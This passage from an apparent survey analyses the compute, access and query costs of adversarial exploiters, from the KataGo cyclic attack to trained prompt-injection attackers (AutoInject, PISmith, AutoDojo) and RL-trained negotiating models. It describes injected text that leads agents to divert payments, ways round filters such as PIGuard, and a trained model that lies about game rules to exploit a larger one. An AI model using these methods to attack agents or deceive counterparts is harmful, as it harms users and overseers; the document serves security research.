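At 164 GPU-days, the exploiter won by capturing large groups that were running out of room, which KataGo nearly always avoided when it had 4,096 visits. Later in training, the exploiter switched to rings and began to set its traps further ahead. Wang and colleagues found the last move at which KataGo could still have saved each of 25 lost games, then counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves against an intermediate exploiter, which had trained on victims with at most 256 visits, and 8.4 against the final exploiter, with KataGo at 10 million visits.

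### Why so few games cost so much

The cyclic exploiter trained on about 1 million games, under 2% of the 56.6 million that KataGo played in training. It averaged 190 GPU-seconds of computation per game, compared with 24 for KataGo and 19 for the pass exploiter.

Most of the difference came from running the victim. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of the exploiter's 600 visits call the victim's network. If the victim uses v visits for its own move, one move by each side takes roughly 300 + v evaluations of that network. That is about 300 when the victim doesn't search, 4,400 when it has 4,096 visits, and 131,000 at the last stage of the curriculum, over 400 times as many as at the start. The real increase is smaller because KataGo stores and reuses some evaluations. The exploiter's own small network adds almost no compute. KataGo's self-play used between 100 and 1,500 visits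 per move.

An attacker has to supply the compute for the victim's deep search only during training. In play, the exploiter still uses 600 visits per move, so it needs much less compute than KataGo at 4,096. Wang and colleagues also tracked compute use during play, because anyone can beat a Go program by letting a copy of it search for longer.

### Other programs and human players

The exploiter had some success against Go programs it had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against Facebook's ELF OpenGo, both at settings that Wang and colleagues expect to be superhuman. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The exploiter was also at a disadvantage because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

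People transferred the attack to other programs much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then, playing without computer help, beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. According to the team's web page *Human games*, he also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on a popular Go server. He lost the fifteenth despite capturing the ring because he was too far behind elsewhere. He also beat that program after giving it nine free stones, a handicap that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

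Pelrine's wins needed no further training computation, but they relied on a weakness the exploiter had already found. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Finding it took 2,223 GPU-days, but anyone who reads the game records can now use it without repeating that computation.

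### From GPU-days to dollars

Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour on demand, or $1.116 with a three-year commitment. The costs below are GPU-days multiplied by 24 and then by these rates. The table includes the first superhuman version of KataGo, which took 513 GPU-days.

| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost on demand | Cost with three-year commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass exploiter | 490 | $1,200 | $550 |
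| Cyclic exploiter, at 94% | 28,900 | $72,000 | $32,000 |
| Cyclic exploiter, final | 53,400 | $132,000 | $60,000 |
| KataGo, first superhuman version | 12,300 | $31,000 | $14,000 |
| KataGo, version attacked | 381,000 | $945,000 | $425,000 |

These figures are conversions at list prices, not amounts anyone paid. Volunteers supplied much of KataGo's computation. The attackers used newer chips, and Wang and colleagues converted that time into V100 time by measuring how fast each chip generated games. Google charges separately for the machine that holds the GPU, which would add to these figures, but it also discounts most spare capacity by 60% to 91%. If the V100 qualifies, the discount would lower the cost of the final cyclic exploiter to between $12,000 and $53,000. The choice of rate greatly changes the dollar amounts but does not change the ratio between the two sides' costs, as long as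 both pay the same price.

### What to count

The figure for KataGo's training compute is an estimate. Wang and colleagues took the documented compute for an earlier stretch of training, 6,730 GPU-days, and scaled it up by the amount of training data. They expected this to underestimate the total. Tseng and colleagues allowed for the deeper search that KataGo used in later training and estimated 21,681 GPU-days for the same network. With their estimate, the cyclic exploiter's training compute falls from 14% of KataGo's to about 10%.

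Using the first superhuman version as the baseline has a much larger effect:

| Exploiter | Share of 15,881 GPU-days | Share of 21,681 | Share of 513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.13% | 0.09% | 4% |
| Cyclic, at 94% | 7.6% | 5.6% | 235% |
| Cyclic, final | 14.0% | 10.3% | 433% |

On the last measure, building the cyclic exploiter took over four times as much compute as building a superhuman Go program, so the attack used little compute only in comparison with a victim that had used far more. But the 513 GPU-days needed for the superhuman program would not have been enough to beat this victim. Ratings in Wang and colleagues' paper imply that a network of about that strength, with 1,600 visits per move, would win fewer than one game in a hundred against the version they attacked, even if that version had only 512 visits. The larger baseline is therefore the right one for someone who wants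 to beat this particular victim, while the smaller one suits a developer who would accept any superhuman program and wants to know whether an attacker could match the compute used to build it.

Counting failed runs would raise the attacker's share, but Wang and colleagues do not give a total for them. They describe at least one extra run, which started from an early KataGo checkpoint. It found a weakness created by the passing rule, so the resulting exploiter lost to KataGo without the rule. Tseng and colleagues used 703 GPU-days on one exploiter but reported 238, the number they calculated they would have needed with better settings. If the same proportion of compute was wasted on the cyclic exploiter, its share would be about 41%. The victim's figure is also incomplete, because it omits the runs before what the KataGo project calls its third major run.

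Researchers' time could easily cost more than the computation. Wang and colleagues' paper has eleven authors and does not report their hours. If the work took two person-years at $150,000 each, the cyclic attack would cost $432,000 including computation, or 46% of KataGo's computing bill, though a fair comparison would also count the years that Wu and others spent on KataGo. For the pass attack, one week's pay at that salary is more than twice the cost of the computation. Repeating either attack would take much less labor because the team has published its code.

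The attackers also didn't have to train the earlier checkpoints themselves. If they had, they would have needed to repeat KataGo's whole training run first, bringing their compute to 114% of KataGo's. This is an extreme case, since an attacker with only the final network can still weaken it by reducing its search, as Timbers and colleagues did. Nobody has measured how much compute the cyclic attack would take that way. Even without search, the final network is as strong as a professional, so the exploiter would start against a harder opponent than an early checkpoint.

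Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a different type of network for 563 GPU-days, then spent another 409 GPU-days adapting the cyclic exploiter to it. The adapted exploiter won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 visits. The exploiter's training compute was 73% of the new program's if one counts only the adaptation, and 467% if one includes everything the exploiter had inherited. Only the lower figure would matter to an attacker who already has the first exploiter.

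### Limits of the compute ratio

An agent trained with far less compute than its opponent can win by playing better, without exploiting a flaw. Wu's first superhuman KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in 239 of 400 games after 1.4 GPU-years of training, about 2% of ELF's 74. That ratio is well below the cyclic exploiter's, yet KataGo won by playing better Go, because Wu had found training methods about fifty times as efficient as ELF's. Telling an exploit from better play requires a non-transitive result, such as the novice's wins over the exploiter.

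Nor does a high ratio prove that a victim is hard to exploit. Tseng and colleagues define a victim's robustness by the cheapest exploiter that any training method could produce:

robustness(π) = min C(ρ) / C(π)

C is training computation, and the minimum is taken over every exploiter ρ that wins at least a chosen share of games against π while using no more computation per move than π does. If the chosen share is one half, the minimum can't exceed 100%, because an attacker could always repeat the victim's training and win half the games. Measured ratios are upper limits on this minimum and can exceed 100%, as the 467% figure does.

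The ratio also means little without the win rate and the victim's settings. The pass attack's 0.13% applies to KataGo without search, a setting hardly anyone who wants strong play would use. Wang and colleagues never trained the attack against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the compute needed for that is unknown. The 14% applies to one network from 2022. KataGo's developers later retrained it on ring positions, which stopped this exploiter but not new ones.

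## What access to the victim an exploiter needs

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo on their own machines as often as they liked. Outsiders usually have much less access to a deployed agent, perhaps a limited number of requests or only a record of what it has already done. With less access, an exploiter can work out less before each attempt, so it tends to need more attempts, and each one may cost money or attract attention.

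### Weights and running copies

White-box access means having the victim's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. An attacker can use them to calculate how a small change to an input would change the network's output, and adjust the attack to suit. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) compares attacks calculated this way with learned ones. The calculated attacks take little computation and can run while the victim is operating. However, the weights encode which actions serve the victim's own goal, so they may not show an attacker how to steer the victim toward a different one.

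Language models raise a similar difficulty. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or a bill, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. A method called GCG uses a model's weights to find text that makes the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. But to divert a payment, the agent must take a particular action with the right account number, and it may get that wrong even after agreeing. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) report in *Learning to Inject* that GCG succeeded in 23% of cases against a small model, Qwen3-4B, while their own method, AutoInject, succeeded in 42.5% without using the weights.

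The victim's weights still help an attacker who can use them well. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks by other researchers that succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defenses. Those attackers had the weights, plenty of computation and full knowledge of the defenses.

Wang and colleagues assumed gray-box access, in which the attacker can't see the weights but can run the victim's network on any input. The attacker can no longer calculate how to adjust an attack, but this is still a strong assumption. In an ordinary game, an opponent sees KataGo's moves one at a time. With gray-box access, the exploiter can also look up the probability of every move in positions that have not come up, and it used these probabilities to search ahead. Lisý and Bowling used similar information in poker when they looked up how often a bot would bet with cards it didn't hold.

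An attacker with a running copy can also lose a million games without the owner noticing. The exploiter's search called KataGo's network about 300 times per move. At 100 moves a game, its million training games would have needed some 30 billion calls. A paid service probably wouldn't allow that, but anyone can download KataGo. Some automated trading systems are similarly open because they publish pricing rules that anyone can query.

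### Playing without a copy

A black-box attacker sees only what the victim does. It can still learn by trial and error, as the robot exploiters of Gleave and colleagues did. But it can't look ahead using the victim's own replies, because it has to make a move to find out how the victim would answer.

Access to more information about the victim does not always help an exploiter. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters to interfere with a simulated robot's motor commands so that it went to the wrong place. Exploiters that received only the commands and the distance to the wrong place got it there about 11 times an episode. Those that also received the robot's sensor readings managed about 6. There were only five exploiters of each kind, so luck may explain part of the gap, and the extra readings may have made the task harder to learn. These exploiters also took a lot of training, 5 million steps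 each, as many as the victim, and they had to be able to alter the victim's outputs.

Black-box training usually explores by adding random noise to the exploiter's actions, which mostly produces slight variations on what it already does. To waste fewer games, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, add a bonus for exploring. Their method, IMAP, trains the exploiter to maximize

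J(attack) + τ · J(exploration)

where J(attack) is higher the less often the victim succeeds. In the version that did best on average, the second term rewards the exploiter for reaching situations unlike any in its earlier games. The program measures how far each new situation lies from its nearest neighbors among the old ones, and pays more for larger distances. Other versions reward variety within recent games, behavior unlike the exploiter's own past behavior, or drawing the victim toward a chosen bad state.

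The bonus can become a distraction once the exploiter has found a weakness, so an optional rule adjusts its weight τ after each update:

λ(new) = λ(old) − η · [J(attack, new) − J(attack, old)]

τ = 1 / (1 + λ)

Here η is a constant, and λ starts at zero. If the attack has become less successful, λ rises and τ falls, so the exploiter puts less weight on exploring.

In the runner-and-blocker game, IMAP won 83.9% of the time as the blocker, compared with 59.6% when Zheng and colleagues ran the method from Gleave and colleagues. The IMAP blocker intercepted the runner instead of lying down. But Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for one of their exploiters in this game, after keeping the best of five, so some of the improvement may be due to a weak baseline run.

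IMAP saved the most queries on a simulated walking robot, where the attacker could slightly alter the victim's sensor readings. It cut the victim's average score from 0.95 to −0.04 within half a million timesteps. An older method, given five million timesteps, only cut the score to 0.85. IMAP therefore used at most a tenth of the older method's budget, and the older method might have needed far more than five million timesteps to match it. The result also depended on the choice of bonus. The bonus that worked here, which draws the victim toward a bad state, achieved almost nothing in three of the other eight tasks of this type. Zheng and colleagues advise trying several bonuses, but an attacker who tries all four may use four times as many queries.

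### Records and substitutes

Sometimes an attacker has only records of the victim's past behavior, such as published games or a trading history. These records can be as good as live play if every situation that matters comes up often enough in them. Suppose an attacker has 100 recorded rounds of the rock-heavy player from the rock-paper-scissors example. If it picks the best reply to the move frequencies in those rounds, it has about a 97% chance of choosing paper.

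Records are much less useful if the weakness lies in situations the victim rarely encounters. Someone who studied only KataGo's ordinary games might learn to predict most of its moves but see little of how it handles a large ring under attack. Records of a successful attack can be enough to exploit the weakness, as they were for Kellin Pelrine.

An attacker can use records, or a limited number of queries, to train a substitute that imitates the victim. The attacker can then practice against the substitute as often as it likes, but it may learn to exploit mistakes that only the substitute makes. Zheng and colleagues cite a 60% success rate in the blocker game for an earlier method that built a substitute, almost the same as the 59.6% they got without one.

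An attacker with no access to the victim has to develop the attack on a different agent and hope it transfers. The KataGo exploiter seldom beat programs it hadn't trained against. Even an old version of the victim may be a poor substitute, since Lee and colleagues expect an exploiter to need retraining if its victim changes significantly.

Results for language models vary widely. Chen and colleagues developed attack texts against GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models. When they kept one goal fixed across 16 banking tasks, the texts worked 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but 1.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight pairs of task and goal from several kinds of work, they worked 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With so few test cases, it is hard to say how much less often attacks succeed when the attacker has no access to the victim.

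### Knowing whether an attack worked

An exploiter that learns from experience also needs to know when it has succeeded, which is usually obvious in a game but may not be elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues point out that an earlier method presented as black-box used the reward from the victim's own training, which an outsider would rarely know. They replaced that reward with a simple signal for whether the victim completed its task.

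Chen and colleagues separate two signals in attacks on language-model agents. The first is whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, which the attacker can observe if, for instance, a payment arrives. The second is whether the agent also finished the user's task, so that the user notices nothing wrong. They consider the second signal realistic only when attackers run their own test environment or developers test their own agent. Their main results use both signals, so these results apply better to those two situations than to an attack by a stranger.

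Ma and colleagues assume the attacker has less access. Someone who diverts payments to their own account can count the payments that arrive but not the attempts that fail, so their attacker learns only how many times each text worked across a set of user requests. When they revealed the result for each request separately, success on travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. When they also revealed why each attempt had failed and how the defense had scored it, overall success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the attacker had started writing texts that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. A better attacker would ignore information that didn't help, so this drop doesn't show that publishing a defense's scores is safe.

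When attacks rarely succeed, an attacker can get extra guidance from a source other than the victim. AutoInject uses a second language model to judge which of two attack texts looks more likely to work, so it can learn even when both fail. Without this step, success on banking tasks fell from 36.6% to 25.0% against GPT-5-nano, but only from 97.7% to 95.1% against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

An agent that checks with its user before acting may block both the attack and the signal the exploiter learns from. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification, which was incompatible with a benchmark that expects agents to act immediately. They suggest that training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions could be an effective defense.

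### How many queries language-model attacks use

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small language model to write injection texts and counted every query to the victim, an open model that its developers had trained to resist injection. Training used 100 cases, passed over them 10 times and tried 15 texts per case each time:

100 × 10 × 15 = 15,000 queries

They then tested PISmith on 1,700 cases from question answering, summarization and similar tasks. They compared it with RL-Hammer, an earlier attacker trained in a similar way, and with three methods that need no training but search for a new text for each case.

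| Method | Training queries | Test queries | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 15,000 | 17,000 | 32,000 | 87% on one try, about 100% in ten |
| RL-Hammer | About 30,000 | 17,000 | 47,000 | 48% on one try, 70% in ten |
| PAIR (search) | 0 | 74,460 | 74,460 | 16% |
| TAP (search) | 0 | 82,110 | 82,110 | 11% |
| Strategy (search) | 0 | 194,140 | 194,140 | 21% |

RL-Hammer uses 30,000 training queries, twice as many as PISmith, because it trains against two models, one of which is undefended and easier to attack. Presumably only about half of those queries reach the defended victim.

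The search methods used so many queries in total partly because there were so many test cases. TAP used about 48 queries per case, whereas PISmith used 10 per case after an initial 15,000. At those rates, PISmith uses fewer queries in total than TAP only if the attacker has more than about 390 cases. The threshold is about 440 cases for PAIR and 140 for Strategy. An attacker with a single target would use fewer queries by searching, but would be much less likely to succeed.

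The bill depends on the length of the queries and the price of tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. If a query and its answer total 2,000 tokens, PISmith's 15,000 training queries would use 30 million tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million tokens, they would cost $30, and all 194,140 of Strategy's would cost about $390. These sums leave out the attacker's own computing and the second model that judged whether each attack had worked.

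Attacks on agents make more use of the victim. Ma and colleagues describe a training schedule for PISmith on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The schedule pairs 7 attack goals with 40 user tasks and makes 10 passes over the pairs, trying 16 texts on each pair in every pass. That makes 44,800 runs, and an agent may call its model several times in one run. At 20,000 tokens a run and the same illustrative price, the runs would cost about $900.

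AutoInject trains separately for each combination of user task and attack goal, using at most 260 queries for each. Covering all 949 combinations in AgentDojo could take up to 246,740 queries, but an attacker may care about only one combination. In the AutoInject paper, RL-Hammer had a budget of 3,900 queries, far below the 30,000 in Yin and colleagues' comparison. A query count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tasks and victim it applies to.

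Ma and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by giving AutoDojo, their own method, the same number of runs as four earlier methods against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. In AutoDojo, a large general-purpose model writes a new text based on which earlier ones worked, for six rounds per target. With no defense, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the best of the others. Against PIGuard, a filter that removes suspicious sentences, the figures were 28.0% and 18.1%. Ma and colleagues also trained PISmith and RL-Hammer on their full published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defense, but AutoDojo still did best against eight.

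AutoDojo's small query budget is a little misleading, because it starts from texts produced by other attacks, including RL-Hammer, and so benefits from the queries they already used. It also writes its texts with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model than the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models used by the two trained attackers. Gemini's training may already have covered much of what those attackers had to learn from the victim.

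### Limiting queries

An operator can cap the number of queries per account. With a cap of 100 a day, one account would take 150 days to send PISmith's 15,000 training queries, and the operator may have updated the victim by then. A hundred accounts could send them in a day and a half.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation by Anthropic. The alleged aim was distillation, or training one model on another's answers, which resembles building a substitute more than searching for an exploit. Still, the volume was over a thousand times the 15,000 queries PISmith needed for training. At the average of about 670 exchanges per account, 23 accounts could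 supply PISmith's queries, and one could supply AutoInject's 260.

Account checks make each extra account harder to obtain. The trade publication AI News recommends stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, along with monitoring for coordinated activity across many accounts. An operator could also look for a long series of variations on one request, most of them failures, which is the pattern a learning exploiter produces. But companies testing their own agents produce the same pattern, and attack tools such as PISmith exist partly for that purpose. A strict rule would therefore block some of the people looking for weaknesses to fix.

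None of these measures applies to an attacker who has a copy of the victim or develops the attack on a substitute. They may also miss prompt injection. In the situation Ma and colleagues study, the attacker posts content and waits for other people's agents to read it, so the queries come from ordinary users' accounts and those users pay for them.

Tight limits may not help much if the victim is easy to attack. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo succeeded in 30.8% of cases after twelve rounds, 28.0% after six and 26.0% after only two. Limits do more when successes are rare. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in q queries is

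1 − (1 − p)^q

If a victim fails once in 10,000 attempts, an exploiter has a 78% chance of finding at least one failure with 15,000 queries, but under 3% with 260. If the victim fails once in 100 attempts, 260 queries give a 93% chance.

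## Small trained language models against large general-purpose ones

A language-model agent that bargains for its owner deals with strangers, so an attacker can be the other party to the deal and doesn't have to plant text for the agent to read, as in prompt injection. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether a small model could learn to exploit a larger one this way. Their exploiter was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion parameters), and its main victim was a frozen copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (about 120 billion).

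### Splitting coins with a frozen model

The game, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds, and in each round two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players send one message each, then both request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The game then reveals both hands and requests, so the players can respond to lies and greed in later rounds.

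The players earn the most in total when they tell the truth and the winning hand takes every coin. The table compares this with other ways to play, using averages per round calculated from the rules.

| Exploiter | Victim | Exploiter earns | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes coins only with the winning hand | Does the same | 50 | 50 |
| Always asks for all ten, but is honest about its hand | Takes coins only with the winning hand | 52.5 | 25 |
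| Always asks for all ten and claims the winning hand | Believes the claim | 55 | 0 |
| Always asks for all ten | Does the same | 27.5 | 27.5 |

When the exploiter lies as well as playing greedily, it gets 2.5 more points a round and the victim gets 25 fewer. In a game that isn't zero-sum, an exploiter's winnings can be a poor measure of the damage it does.

Piche and colleagues trained the small model with ordinary reinforcement learning. It played groups of games with the same hands, and training reinforced its behavior in the games where it scored higher than in the others. It did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to outscore GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept widening. One of its tricks was to claim that scissors beat rock, so GPT-OSS-120B should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and in the example the researchers examined, its written reasoning dealt with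 arithmetic, not whether the other player might be lying.

A similar run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, began to produce results after about 150 steps. Each run took about 56 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or about $170 at an illustrative $3 an hour. The GPT-5 nano run also cost about $300 in model usage fees.

The result for GPT-OSS-120B is an average of three runs, but the result for GPT-5 nano comes from a single run. Both victims ran at low reasoning effort and might have played better with more.

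### When cooperating is the best response

The same paper contains a contrary result, which is easiest to see in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the opponent did last. Over ten rounds, a learner would earn the following totals:

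| Learner's strategy | Against a player who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Cooperate, then defect in round ten | 32 | 32 | 1 |

Constant defection is the best response to an unconditional cooperator, but against tit-for-tat it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each of the remaining nine. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. This earns only 2 points more than cooperating throughout. A predictable player loses at matching pennies, but an opponent who perfectly predicts tit-for-tat, which is completely predictable, can do little better than cooperate.

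Piche and colleagues trained agents to behave in roughly this way with an algorithm called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. If A₁(t) is the agent's advantage at turn t and A₂(t) is the other player's, Advantage Alignment instead uses

A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

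where the sum runs over earlier turns k. The constant γ, slightly below one, gives recent turns more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has lately done better than expected, the sum is positive and training favors actions that help the other player. If it has done worse, the sum is negative and training favors actions that hurt the other player. With β at zero, the agents became greedy in every run.

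In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points a round with each other. Against greedy agents they scored 26.2 and their opponents 30.0, so the greedy agents scored less than they would have by cooperating. Greedy opponents exploited agents trained to maximize the two players' combined score, scoring 50.6 to their 17.5.

Piche and colleagues then froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new learners against them, as they had against GPT-OSS-120B. The learners could not gain an advantage over the frozen agents and ended up cooperating.

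The learners' failure to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents does not prove that no exploit exists. Each learner trained for about 12 hours, compared with 56 against GPT-OSS-120B, although the number of games may have differed less because a large victim is slower to run. The comparison also favors the Advantage Alignment agents because they had already trained on this game for about 48 hours. The result is evidence that a fixed agent can resist exploitation in a game it has trained for, but it does not show how to protect a general-purpose model in the varied deals its owner may have it negotiate.

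The method was not very reliable either. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, failed. Instructing a model without this training to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the more complicated games.

### Exploiters and specialists

As with Go programs, a small model may outscore a large one because it is better at the task. Such a specialist does well against nearly everyone, whereas an exploiter does well against one victim. A defender can stop an exploiter by removing the victim's weakness, but this does not weaken a specialist. An attacker can also spread the cost of training a specialist over many victims.

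One way to tell an exploiter from a specialist is to test the trained model against opponents it never met in training, and against weak opponents that any competent player would beat. Some opponents are harder than others, so its score should be compared with other models' scores against the same opponents. An exploiter should lose most of its advantage when the opponent changes, while a specialist should keep much of it. The clearest sign of an exploiter is losing to a weak player, as the one trained against KataGo did.

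Piche and colleagues report neither test for the model they trained against GPT-OSS-120B. Some of its success probably had little to do with that victim. The greedy agents that took 50.6 points a round from cooperators had trained by self-play and never against cooperators, so an overly generous player may lose to anyone who asks for everything. The lie about scissors looks more like an exploit, because the self-play agents were honest about their hands. But separate training runs learned the same lie against both OpenAI models, so it may work on others too.

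### A buyer trained to haggle

Research on bargaining in 2026 gives a better chance to apply the test. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a frozen seller, which was an untrained copy of the same model. The two haggled over real Amazon products for up to six rounds. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

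R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost, each known only to its owner. Failing to agree scored zero, and offering more than the budget scored −1. The reward is verifiable in the sense that a program can calculate it without anyone judging the conversation. Where the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, any deal gave a negative reward, so the buyer had to learn to walk away.

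In one test, the buyer had $56 to spend on a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and went up to $56 on its next turn, which left it nothing to gain. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the cologne for $30. It saved $26 of the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost, for a reward of 0.79.

Training took 60 iterations of 512 negotiations, about 31,000 in all, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases:

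1. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to open far below its budget.
2. Up to iteration 20, it opened so low that many talks ended without a deal.
3. Up to iteration 30, it raised its opening offers a little and closed more deals.
4. From then on, it lowered them again but still reached a deal about 90% of the time, usually after a longer conversation.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The buyer may also have learned how far it could push this seller. The software rejected any reply in which the seller went below its own cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's crudest mistakes.

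The table shows what several models earned as buyers, first against the seller used in training and then against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, which the trained buyer had never faced.

| Buyer | Reward against the training seller | Reward against GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Same model, untrained | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.18 |
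| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking (671 billion) | 0.32 | 0.12 |

In the first column, the large models are the trained buyer's competitors, so beating them is not exploiting them. The second column is more relevant, but the paper gives 0.41 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus in completed deals. These two numbers should differ, because a quarter of the talks ended without a deal. If 0.41 is the share, the reward is nearer 0.31, and the same correction lowers GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer to about 0.17.

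Even with the correction, the trained buyer earned nearly twice as much as GPT-5.4 from a seller it had not seen in training, about the same ratio as against the seller it trained on. It also kept its lead when Liu and colleagues told the original seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. They did not test deliberately weak sellers, but nothing in these results suggests that the buyer relies on a single tactic.

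Training against a fixed opponent doesn't always work so well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed frontier model then restored the number of deals but lost some of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues blame a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. The imitation stage also made the models' share of the surplus more even across cheap and expensive items, and this carried over to unfamiliar opponents.

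### Sellers of four sizes

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each contract had seven to ten terms. On some, such as price, one side's gain was the other's loss, while others left room for trades that helped both. A seller scored from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal.

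They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table gives average scores over 1,152 negotiations per seller.

| Seller | Untrained | Standard rate, 104 steps | Triple rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504. The 12B model was about as good as either before reinforcement learning, so its later lead is not all due to that training. The 4.5B model needed the training to match them.

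At the standard learning rate, the smallest model seemed unable to learn, and larger models gained more. Tripling the rate gave the smallest model a modest gain and the 4.5B model the largest gain of the four, despite about half as many steps. A tester whose small exploiter learns nothing may just have picked a bad learning rate. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version once, and their two smaller models have a different design from the larger ones, so the effect of size alone remains uncertain.

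A 2.3B seller trained at ten times the standard rate averaged 0.473, apparently the best result for that size. Its whole gain over the untrained model came against one buyer, GPT-5.6-Terra, where its score rose by 0.112. Against Claude Sonnet 5, its score changed by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. It closed fewer deals than the untrained model (88%, down from 94%), and when talks failed, it had typically repeated the same refusal to concede on every turn. Its messages also deteriorated, with stray fragments of formatting in 92% of them.

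This seller is the closest to an exploiter in these bargaining studies, though its target seems to be a family of models rather than a single model. It trained against two GPT buyers, and the buyer it beat was also a GPT model. Tabacof and Joglekar tested only one buyer from each family, so they can't rule out that the difference comes from those two particular models. If the weakness is shared across the GPT family, it persisted from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, so replacing a victim with its successor may not stop an exploiter.

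The 31B seller trained at triple the standard rate scored almost exactly the same against both buyers, as expected of a specialist. About half of its gain came from the buyer's losses, and the combined value of its deals rose. When the 31B seller was trained at the standard rate, the buyer's losses accounted for 93% of its gain. Neither version faced a deliberately weak buyer, and neither did measurably better than the untrained model at selling used cars, which were absent from training.

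### One seller and several buyers

A team that included several of the same researchers then made the trained 30B buyer the frozen opponent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller of the same size to bargain with three copies of that buyer at once. Each copy had a different secret budget. The seller could send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it had to decide whom to pursue. Its reward for a sale at price P was

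R = (P − C) / (L − C), up to a maximum of 1

where L is the public list price and C is the seller's cost. It scored zero without a sale and −1 if it offered to sell below cost. Over 72 training steps it first learned not to sell at a loss, then to close more deals, and finally to find the richest buyer and hold out for a high price.

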